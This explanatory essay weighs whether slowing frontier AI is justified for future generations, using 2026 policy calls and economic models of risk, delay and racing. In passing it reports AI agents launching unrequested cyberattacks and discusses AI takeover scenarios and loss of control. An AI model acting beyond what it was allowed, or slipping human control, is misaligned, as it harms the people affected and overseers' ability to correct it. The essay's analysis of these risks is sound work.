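# Should frontier AI be slowed to protect future people? The intergenerational arguments and their accounting

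## What does slowing frontier AI mean, and what has to be justified?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, together with the work of building stronger ones. Slowing it means reducing the rate at which those capabilities grow. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies said they wanted this, so that work on safety could catch up. A slowdown would postpone things that people alive today badly want, such as cures for diseases, but it might lower the chance of a catastrophe after which no future people would be born. Economists and philosophers have long debated how much living people should give up for later generations, for example in saving and climate policy, and the same question now applies to AI.

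### The calls of 2026

On July 28, 2026, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signers, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, because society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted by Manton Reece, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

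A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, offered concrete ways to do it. In July the group had already proposed that governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than humans, until 2040, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). Its August proposals concentrate on one reason for slowing, reducing the risk that humanity permanently loses power over its own affairs or dies out.

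On September 12, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In 2023 he had thought slowing made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He wrote that two developments had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

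The four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to copy Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked Amodei's essay to his own proposal for a standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026).

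President Trump rejected the idea, calling the warnings a hoax and saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", meaning the race with China (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, The Straits Times, 2026). His former AI adviser David Sacks suspected the companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. House Speaker Mike Johnson also resisted, saying that industries can regulate themselves (*Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, The Week, 2026). The White House later shifted its position somewhat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, Amodei credited the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence with advocating steps like embedded evaluators across the industry.

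Trump's objections are about facts and strategy. If the danger is imaginary, no theory of what the living owe to later people can justify a slowdown, and if slowing only lets a less careful country take the lead, it may protect nobody. Neither objection addresses the moral question, but the people who called for slowing did not press it very hard either. Amodei opens his September essay with the benefits of cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, faster growth and a renaissance of democracy. The two developments that convinced him threaten people within months or years. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September alarm, wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives", and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the odds that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Most readers of those warnings expect to be alive in a decade. The AI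 Futures Project comes closest to arguing on behalf of future people, since it names a flourishing future for humanity as the goal and treats permanence as the thing to fear. But it assumes that this future is important and doesn't argue about what anyone owes to the people in it.

### Slowing, pausing and banning

A pause would stop the growth of frontier capabilities temporarily, and a ban would stop it permanently. Amodei wants neither. He wrote in September that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable. His proposals are fairly modest, starting with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successors, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence*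 (2026). He would also let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. He gives no values for those thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa su próximo modelo* (2026). Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

The AI Futures Project goes further. Its first option is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A second option would reserve, for example, 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving about 5% for making models stronger. A third would allow companies to do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The group would most like a ceiling on risk, if someone could run it competently,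 with outside assessors estimating how dangerous each company's operations are.

How long a slowdown could last depends on which countries join. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted alone, so domestic measures would slow frontier AI for about a year at most. An international agreement could slow it for years, perhaps decades.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI. A permanent ban needs a much stronger defence than a slowdown because it gives up whatever benefits only such systems could bring, instead of delaying them.

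Amodei's November essay gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. Only the first loses its force if the authoritarian states pause too. So Mowshowitz, in his reply, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everybody. The request is fair because it exposes a confusion between the ethical question of whether such a pause would be worth having and the diplomatic question of whether all the relevant countries would agree to it.

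Slower growth in capabilities is also different from slower deployment, which means slower spread of existing models. Capabilities can stall while deployment grows, as when a company has to spend all its computing power on serving customers and has none left to improve its models. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the AI Futures Project's July plan, includes the claim that AI frozen at today's level would still transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did. That forecast comes from people who favour slowing, and it may overestimate the effect. But if it is roughly right, slowing capabilities would sacrifice only the benefits that need stronger models than today's, and counting all of AI's benefits as lost would overstate the sacrifice.

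### Extinction, loss of control and recoverable disaster

People use "catastrophe" for outcomes that call for quite different moral treatment.

Extinction means that everyone dies and nobody comes after them. In a lasting loss of control, people survive, at least for a while, but AI systems hold the power and no later generation can take it back. How bad this would be depends on how those systems treat people. In the worst case, human welfare is lost as completely and permanently as in extinction, and both then count as existential catastrophes. A recoverable disaster can still be enormous. Amodei's hijacked internet might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and an engineered disease could kill millions, but the survivors would rebuild, and their descendants might live as well as they would have without the disaster.

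The AI Futures Project supposes, as an example, that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover and that good regulation could cut this to around 40%. These are chances of losing control. The chance of extinction could be much lower, so it helps to keep the two separate. The group also admits that it is hard to say when a takeover has happened. An early marker would be a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own datacenter, and a late one would be the deaths of more than a billion people.

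Recoverable disasters mostly hurt people who are alive or soon will be, and society can learn from them. The Hugging Face incident did little damage, and it helped change the minds of people who run AI companies. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle this kind of harm. A loss of control that leaves people alive is worse because it may make life bad for generation after generation of people who will actually exist. Extinction differs in that it would kill about eight billion people and leave no one afterward to be worse off. Whether it is vastly worse than those deaths alone depends on whether people who never come to exist matter morally.

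### Who pays and who gains

Slowing frontier AI would delay medical, economic and scientific gains, and some people would die before those gains reached them. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a slowdown of a year or two would put other families in the same position. The benefit of slowing is a lower chance of catastrophe, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts his group's plan.

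People alive now have reasons both to oppose and to favour slowing AI. They would suffer nearly all the deaths that delay causes, most of them among the old and the sick, but an early catastrophe would kill them too. A healthy 20-year-old can wait two years for a cancer drug and has perhaps 60 years of life to protect, so she has more reason to favour slowing than a patient who needs the drug this winter.

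The next group is people who will exist whether or not AI is slowed, such as most children born in the next few years. They would live nearly their whole lives after a short delay ended, so they would lose less from it than their grandparents would.

The largest group by far may be the people who will exist only if there is no catastrophe. A short delay does them almost no harm, because someone living in 2200 will hardly care whether a cure arrived in 2031 or 2033. A catastrophe would take away their whole lives, if it makes sense to say that a person who never exists has lost anything.

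The boundary between the last two groups depends on the kind of disaster. If humanity went extinct in 2035, there would be no people in 2100, but if it survived a takeover, the people of 2100 would have a grievance that even someone who cares only about actual people can recognise. Any large policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so very few of the particular individuals of 2100 would exist regardless of what the present generation chose to do.

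### Four basic concepts

The *hazard rate* is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given month or year, if it has not happened already. The AI Futures Project suggests that a government might hold each company to about 1% a month, which compounds to about 11% over a year. If there are three such companies and their risks are independent, the combined rate is about 3% a month, and the chance of catastrophe reaches 40% after about 17 months. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

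A *social welfare function* is a rule that ranks outcomes by the welfare of everyone counted. Suppose that racing ahead gives the present generation 10 units of welfare and the next generation 2, while slowing down gives each of them 5. A rule that adds up welfare favours racing, 12 to 10. Given the same facts, maximin, which compares outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off, favours slowing, 5 to 2.

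*Pure time preference*, written ρ, is the yearly rate at which welfare loses weight only because it comes later. If ρ is 1%, happiness a century from now counts for about 37% as much as the same happiness today. If ρ is zero, the two count equally.

Economists also discount future money because later people will probably be richer and need an extra dollar less. The size of this effect depends on the *curvature of utility*, written γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. If γ is 2, an extra dollar does a quarter as much good for someone who is twice as rich. So the higher γ is, the less is gained by making rich people richer, and the less it matters if that gain is delayed.

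### What a justification has to answer

Someone who wants to justify slowing frontier AI for the sake of later people has to answer four questions.

1. What does delay buy? If companies learn nothing in the extra time, the same danger simply arrives later.
2. What does a catastrophe cost? The answer differs for extinction, for lasting loss of control and for a disaster from which people recover.
3. Whose welfare counts? The count may stop at people alive now, or take in those who will exist anyway, or extend to everyone who could exist if things go well.
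4. How is that welfare combined? Two people can agree on every probability and on who counts, and still disagree about slowing because one adds up welfare and the other looks first to whoever is worst off.

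## Does slower development lower the total risk of catastrophe?

Every argument for slowing frontier AI on behalf of later generations needs an estimate of how much risk a month of delay removes. If a month lowers the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points, even someone who gives future people little weight may accept the delay. If it lowers the chance by a thousandth of a point, someone who cares a great deal about future people may still find better ways to help them. And if delay raises the risk, faster development is in the interest of both living and future people.

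*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives an early estimate that a one-year delay would cut the risk from superintelligence by about 1 percent. Humanity would face its other dangers for a year longer, but natural disasters would add only about 0.0001 percent to the risk, and nuclear war, at one chance in 1,000 per century, about 0.001 percent. At those rates, delay removes roughly a thousand times as much risk as it adds. The comparison depends heavily on the 1 percent figure, which nobody can measure. It also leaves out the danger from AI systems that already exist, an omission that mattered little in 2022 but matters more since the Hugging Face incident.

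### State risk and step risk

*State risk* builds up with the time people spend at a given level of technology. There is some chance each year that countries with nuclear weapons will use them, and some chance each month that a powerful AI model in use will do something disastrous. *Step risk*, or transition risk, comes from moving to a more powerful technology. Training a model unlike any before it carries the same step risk whether the company does it in March or in October.

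Suppose AI must pass through three levels before the danger ends. Each level carries a state risk of 0.1 percent a month, and each step up carries a step risk of 2 percent. If companies spend six months at each level, the state risk comes to about 1.8 percent and the step risk to 6 percent, for a total of about 7.8 percent. If they slow down to twelve months at each level, the state risk doubles to 3.6 percent while the step risk stays at 6 percent, so the total rises to 9.6 percent. But if researchers use the extra eighteen months to find methods that halve both risks, the total falls to 4.8 percent.

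The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes the hazard rate at any moment as

λ = (h + kv) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard of the current model, v is the speed at which capability grows, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. If S stays at zero, the hazards over the whole climb add up to

H = ∫(h/v) dF + ∫k dF

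where F is the level of capability. Halving the speed doubles the first integral and doesn't touch the second. So an even slowdown can lower the total only by raising S. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), which means that a total hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent chance.

### How long to wait

A simple model shows when waiting stops being worthwhile. Imagine that humanity can launch a superintelligent system once, at a time of its choosing. Until then, other dangers could destroy it at a yearly hazard rate h. Launching at time t causes a catastrophe with probability p(t), which falls as safety research goes on. A successful launch ends the danger for good. The chance of coming through both the wait and the launch is

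e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

To find the best launch date, take the logarithm, −ht + ln(1 − p(t)), and set its derivative to zero. This gives

−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) = h

The left side is the yearly percentage improvement in the chance of a safe launch. As long as it exceeds h, humanity should wait. Gan credits Damon Binder's 2021 model of deployment risk for this balance of added safety against added exposure, along with Nick Bostrom, who has since used it to ask what timing would suit people already alive.

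Suppose the launch risk starts at 10 percent and falls continuously at a rate of 10 percent a year, while waiting carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. The first year of waiting cuts the launch risk by almost a full percentage point and adds only a tenth of a point of risk from the wait itself. Each further year reduces the launch risk by less, but the waiting hazard stays the same. The two effects balance when p/(1 − p) = 0.01, where p is the launch risk. The best time to launch is therefore after roughly 23 years, when the launch risk has fallen to about 1 percent. Waiting until then raises humanity's overall chance of survival from 90 percent to almost 97 percent.

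The best wait depends heavily on h, the hazard of waiting, and also on how quickly the launch risk falls. If h is 1 percent a year, the best wait shrinks from 23 years to about one, and humanity should accept a launch risk of 9 percent. With the original h, waiting is worthwhile only if the launch risk falls by more than 0.9 percent a year. A higher starting risk lowers that threshold, and at 75 percent, waiting is worthwhile even if the risk falls by as little as 0.04 percent a year. People who think the present danger is enormous therefore need to expect only modest progress from safety research to favour some delay.

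The model also counts against a permanent ban. If h never falls, the chance of survival, e^(−ht), shrinks toward zero, and a humanity that never launches superintelligence is certain to perish eventually. But if h is 0.1 percent a year, humanity has an even chance of lasting about 700 years. The conclusion also depends on the strong assumption that only superintelligence could remove the other dangers.

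### The argument that growth makes people safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that there is usually no trade-off between growth and survival. It first considers only state risk, where each level of technology has its own hazard rate. The total risk is the sum of those hazards, each multiplied by the time people spend at that level. If technology eventually becomes safe enough for the sum to be finite, moving faster makes it smaller. If the sum is infinite, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Acceleration may look reckless to the people living through it, since the hazard can rise for a while, but standing still at a risky level is worse because the risk keeps adding up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The yearly hazard might fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear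 standoffs of the twentieth century again.

They acknowledge two limits of this argument. It gives no reason why later technology should be safe, and it covers only an acceleration that moves everything forward together. In their counterexample, the hazard is a danger A multiplied by a safety factor that improves with calendar time, as (1 + t)^(−2). If A grows as (1 + t)^k, total risk is finite when k is below 1 and infinite when k is 1 or more. Speeding up the dangerous technology while safety improves at its old pace can therefore turn possible survival into certain catastrophe.

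This counterexample seems more relevant to frontier AI than the main model does. Amodei and the signers of the July letter worry that capabilities are advancing faster than alignment research, testing and law. Slowing capabilities gives these time to catch up if they improve independently of AI progress, but delays them too if they improve only because AI gets stronger. Both are probably true to some extent. Alignment researchers learn a lot from stronger models, as Amodei argues, but a new model doesn't make legislatures pass laws much faster.

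Next, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can buy safety by giving up some consumption. They write the hazard as proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is now the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. They assume β is larger than α, so a society can lower the hazard by holding its consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety. A poor society takes the risks because it badly needs the consumption. As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they sacrifice more for safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, in what they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Long-run survival is possible only if γ, the curvature of utility, is above 1. In this model, faster growth helps because it shortens the time at risky levels and because the prospect of a richer future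 gives people a reason to spend more on protecting it now.

The effect is small. With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year today, growth of 2 percent and γ at 1.5, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises that chance by about 0.7 of a percentage point. Under the same assumptions, holding all technology still for one year would lower it by about 0.07 of a point. So someone could accept the whole model and still favour slowing AI for a year, if doing so lowered the risk from AI by more than a tenth of a point. The model also assumes a planner who responds sensibly to danger, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that sufficiently extreme policy failures can reverse the result. Trump's response to the September warnings suggests that nobody can count on such a planner.

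Their last model deals with step risk, which they call transition risk. The hazard at any moment depends on the speed of technological progress raised to a power ζ. The total risk over a given amount of progress then depends on speed to the power ζ − 1, so the effect of slowing down depends on whether ζ is above or below 1. If ζ equals 1, each new technology is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. The speed of the pulls doesn't matter, and stopping helps only by avoiding the remaining ones. If ζ is below 1, moving faster is safer. If ζ is above 1, several new technologies are more dangerous arriving together than one by one, and slowing down lowers the risk even if nobody learns anything general about safety. Rapid self-improvement by AI could well fit this last case, because researchers would have little time to study one model before the next arrived. A sensible policy response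 widens the range of cases in which acceleration is safer, but whether it is safer in a particular case remains an empirical question.

In the paper's newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, they write, there is no trade-off between consumption and survival. This is a good argument against stagnation but a much weaker one against pacing, because growth could still be faster than the safest rate.

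### What a year of delay could buy

Gan tries to quantify the effects of slowing frontier AI in particular. In his model, a company's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the company uses 50 percent of it to make models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. The dangerous period begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. Gan assumes the danger is then over, perhaps because an AI that capable, if still under control, can help align its successors.

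Gan takes his main inputs from the AI Futures Project: the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the 40 percent chance under a well-run cap on risk, and the year that a rival country would need to catch up. He also uses the group's estimate that the dangerous period would last 18 months at full speed. He then supposes that the cap works like a 12-month pause at the start, and solves for how productive safety research would have to be to lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. He finds that each month of ordinary safety research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Over a year, this cuts the total hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause itself adds 0.02 of exposure, bringing the total to 0.51, which corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

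The exchange rate is a judgement, which the model converts into a more usable form. A month of delay at the very start lowers the total hazard by about 0.12, or the probability of catastrophe by roughly 3 percentage points. Later months of delay reduce the risk less. By month 16 of 18, a pause with ordinary safety effort raises the risk, because the AI model then in use is already dangerous and few development steps remain that new knowledge could make safer. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, so a government that waits for clear signs of trouble may miss the time when slowing would have helped most.

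If the full-speed risk is lower, each month of delay reduces it by less. Gan notes that one forecasting group put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. At a full-speed risk of 10 percent and the same productivity, the first month would lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points, which is still a lot for one month.

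Under one of Gan's plans, learn-then-replay, a company stops capability research for a year and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then makes the same 18-month advance in capabilities that it would have made without the pause. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the advance takes only an eighth of it, and the rest goes to safety research. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent under this plan, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

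The 8 percent and 75 percent risks rest on different assumptions. The 75 percent uses Gan's fitted value for the productivity of safety research, while the 8 percent assumes that research is only 0.69 times as productive. Comparing them understates the plan's benefit, because the plan leaves a risk of only 2 percent at the fitted value, and weaker safety research would push the full-speed risk above 75 percent. The 13 percent loss over five years is more painful than it sounds, because customers would get nothing for two and a half years. It looks modest because growing computing power makes the later years so valuable. If the dangerous period lasted 36 months at full speed, the loss from the same plan would be 43 percent.

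The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Gan asks whether a government could promise both to limit monthly danger to about 1.6 percent per company and to keep the delay to a year or less. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Even with every computer working on safety, each halving takes about three months at the fitted productivity. No policy can keep both promises if productivity is below 0.57 of the fitted value, but learn-then-replay can if it is at least 0.69. If half of what researchers learn from weak models fails to carry over to strong ones, that policy needs more than the fitted productivity. Such uncertainty has led other economists to look for speed limits that work even in the worst case.

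If safety research achieves nothing, some slowdowns raise the chance of catastrophe. Guaranteeing customers and safety researchers a minimum share of computing power, as the AI Futures Project suggests, would raise it by about 5 percentage points, and making companies do research with older models would raise it by about 17. A one-year pause at the start would still lower it by almost 5 points, because the company would resume with more computing power and rush through the most dangerous levels. Relying on that result would be unwise, because rushing would itself be dangerous if step risk grows more than in proportion to speed.

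A company can also expand safety research without slowing capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a company that keeps capability research at full speed and takes the extra computing power for safety from its customers. When customers give up 11.5 percent of their services during the dangerous period, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a milder scenario. For the same loss of services, the best tested plan that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point. Some of the safety that people credit to delay therefore comes from research that could happen without it. Delay is worthwhile when society wants the risk much lower than 51 percent and will accept a larger loss of services to get there.

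### When only one company slows

A company that expects a rival to overtake it has reasons to hurry that humanity does not share. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts three companies into the same 18-month scenario. A catastrophe would ruin all of them, but each bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates, and arriving early improves its odds of winning the market. Gan sets the strength of this competition so that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research. Such a company accepts another month of delay only if the month cuts total hazard by at least 0.083. If the companies all had to move at the same speed, they would accept the extra month for a cut of at least 0.0025.

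If one of the three companies almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three follow the same rule, it falls to 6 percent. One company's restraint therefore lowers the risk by about a quarter as much as a common rule would, which contradicts the claim that one-sided slowing is useless. But if the commercial prize were smaller than Gan assumes, the rivals would respond to a small amount of restraint by speeding up.

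The common rule that lowers the risk to 6 percent also lengthens the climb to 69 months, which no country could accept if a rival were a year behind. With delay limited to 12 months, the best common speed leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay takes exactly as long and leaves a 2 percent chance at the same productivity. The results differ because companies use their computing power differently. In the 47 percent case, safety research keeps its usual 5 percent share, and nearly all the rest goes to serving customers. A treaty or law that limited speed but ignored safety work could therefore waste most of the added time. Safety work also helps less without a speed limit, because companies that feel safer race harder. When Gan makes each of the three companies put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, they raise capability research to 75 percent, and the risk falls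 only to 54 percent.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn also study this conflict in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. In their model, each company chooses once how to divide its resources between speed and safety. According to Gan, they find that splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources toward speed. Because each company chooses only once, the model cannot show whether one company's restraint might persuade another to follow.

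*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate, more slowly than the companies can move. Once the leader gets ahead of safety, both companies are in danger until safety catches up, even if they pause. If the danger is small compared with the profit from getting ahead, the companies race. If it is large, permanent racing is not stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even when its rival never does. In between, racing and joint restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other.

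Fudenberg and Koh give an example of the middle case. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses its lead and gets a slightly lower payoff than if it had raced, 0.3396 against 0.3448 on their scale. The same slowdown works if the rival is willing to stop once it has caught up, because both then stay within safe limits permanently. So one-sided slowing can start a joint slowdown, but the leader has to give up its lead first. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. An American government would find it hard to accept losing its lead.

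Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can hide its strongest models for some months before release can abandon restraint and build a lasting lead before its rival notices. In the middle case, joint restraint survives only if that delay is short enough. Amodei and Altman have promised to give outside evaluators access to unreleased models, which would shorten the delay.

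## How is a catastrophe weighed against present benefits?

A slowdown that lowers the risk of extinction also postpones cures and growth, so comparing these effects requires measuring lives and living standards on one scale. Economists usually do this by looking at what people give up for safety in everyday life. The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method to AI. His answers range from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to refusing a 2 percent chance, depending mostly on how much he assumes people who are already rich gain from getting richer.

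### When to switch the AI off

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when a society should continue with AI and when it should stop. In his simplest model, society chooses the number of years, T, to run a powerful AI before switching it off. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, and everyone dies with probability δ each year. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT), and the chance that anyone is still alive is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. He sets the utility of being dead to zero.

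Expected welfare is then

e^(−δT) × N × u(c) / ρ

where N is the number of people, u(c) is the yearly utility of someone who consumes c, and ρ is the rate of pure time preference. N and ρ only scale the total, so neither changes the best T. A larger or longer future makes the possible gain and the possible loss bigger in the same proportion.

One more year of AI raises everyone's consumption by g and costs a probability δ of losing everything. Running it is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is no larger than g, so society should stop when

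v(c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It equals u(c) / (u′(c) × c), the utility of living for a year divided by the utility a year's consumption would provide if every dollar added only as much as the last one.

Jones puts v(c) at about 6 for the United States today, meaning that a year of life is worth about six times what a person spends in it. American policymakers value a typical life at around $10 million. A 40-year-old has perhaps 40 years left, so each year is worth about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year. A year can be worth more than a person spends in it because the $10 million figure reflects small trades, such as giving up $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death. People make such trades by giving up their least important purchases, while a year's spending also covers the food and shelter they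 need most.

In this model, slowing AI helps only if it lowers the yearly risk by a larger proportion than it lowers growth, as it would if researchers used the time to make AI safer. If companies halve their speed, and growth (g) and yearly risk (δ) both halve, the ratio g/δ stays the same. Society then runs the AI for twice as long to reach the same consumption, and takes the same total risk.

### Ten percent growth and a 1 percent risk

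In the working-paper version of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year, compared with the American average of 2 percent over the past 150 years. He made up two yearly extinction risks, 1 percent and 2 percent, to show how the rule behaves.

If the extinction risk is 1 percent a year, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until the value of a year of life rises from six years of consumption to ten. How long that takes depends on γ, the curvature of utility. If γ is 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, and so does the value of a year of life. The logarithm must rise by 4, so consumption must grow about 55-fold. By comparison, American GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. If consumption grows at 10 percent a year, the AI must run for 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 33 percent.

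If γ is 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption and today's American level is 1. The value reaches ten when consumption is 57 percent higher than today. Society stops at that point, after 4.5 years, having taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. If γ is 3, it stops after 2.4 years, with a 2 percent risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner used a γ of 1.5 in their example about growth and safety. With that value, society stops after about eight years under Jones's rule, with an 8 percent risk.

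At a yearly risk of 2 percent, g/δ is 5. A year of an average American's life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. The break-even risk is about 1.7 percent a year. The AI Futures Project's suggested limit for each company, 1 percent a month, is several times higher. If the catastrophe killed everyone, growth would have to exceed 70 percent a year for higher consumption alone to make that risk worthwhile for Americans.

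Logarithmic utility also implies that making AI safer can justify a higher total risk of extinction. Suppose engineers halve the yearly risk to 0.5 percent. Society should then run the AI for 140 years, which raises the total chance of extinction from 33 to 50 percent. It is hard to believe that anyone should respond to a safer technology by accepting that much more risk. Jones presents these calculations as a way to see which assumptions matter, and this one suggests that logarithmic utility is a poor guide to gambles of this size.

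### Why infinite wealth adds so little

When γ is above 1, utility from consumption has an upper limit. With γ at 2, Jones's formula for yearly utility is 7 − 1/c. An average American today (c = 1) has a utility of 6, someone with ten times as much consumption has 6.9, and someone with infinite consumption has 7. Infinite consumption would therefore raise today's utility by only a sixth, while an early death would take away all of it.

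Jones uses this in a richer model that compares having AI with never having it. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, growth is faster, but there is a single risk of extinction at the start, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. In the most extreme case, AI brings a "singularity", meaning immediate infinite consumption. With γ at 2, its benefit is at most a seventh of the highest possible welfare, and ordinary growth would deliver half of that anyway, after discounting later years. The highest acceptable risk is therefore one fourteenth, or about 7 percent. If AI only raises growth to 10 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent. With γ at 3, the limits are 2.6 percent for the singularity and 1.9 percent for 10 percent growth.

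Near γ = 1, the highest acceptable extinction risk in the same model is 93 percent for the singularity and 35 percent for fast growth. If γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing.

In his slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones sums up the published article with somewhat stricter figures. Logarithmic utility still justifies a 33 percent risk, but the limit is "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3.

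New products may raise the ceiling by improving the best life that money can buy. Tom Houlden (2024) attributes this point to Philip Trammell in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that explains and extends Jones's work. A person with unlimited money a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics, and AI might invent things that matter as much. Jones's formula sets the ceiling using the value that Americans place on their lives today, so it may understate what a very advanced economy could offer. This is a good reason not to take the 7 percent figure literally. But the ceiling would have to rise a great deal to make risks of a third look sensible, and much of that rise would probably come from medicine, which Jones treats separately.

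### Who would take the gamble

The value of a year of life rises with consumption, so rich and poor people should disagree about AI even if they agree on the probabilities. With γ = 2 again, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who lives on half the American average, and 13 to someone who lives on twice the average. The poorer person should accept an AI that brings 10 percent growth and a 2 percent yearly risk, but the average American should refuse it. The richer person should refuse it even at a 1 percent risk.

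Most people in the world consume far less than the average American, so a calculation for all of humanity would probably accept more risk than Jones's does. This is a serious objection to treating caution as obviously fair to everyone, since delay does the most harm where people still lack basic goods. However, everyone in the model gets the same percentage growth. If the profits from frontier AI went mainly to people who are already rich, the poor would share the danger without the gains that could make it worthwhile for them.

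People also differ in γ. Jones wonders in his slides whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk averse. If so, the people who run AI companies may be willing to take risks that most of the public would refuse, even without counting their private returns.

### Longer lives change the answer

Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. The ceiling on utility limits the value of extra consumption but not of extra years of life, because a cure and an extinction both change a person's chance of being alive and so are, in his words, "in the same units".

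He supposes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With 10 percent growth, the highest acceptable risk of extinction rises from 35 to 57 percent for γ near 1, from 4.9 to 29 percent for γ = 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent for γ = 3. Replacing fast growth with infinite consumption hardly changes the results for γ of 2 or 3, which shows that much of the benefit now comes from longer lives.

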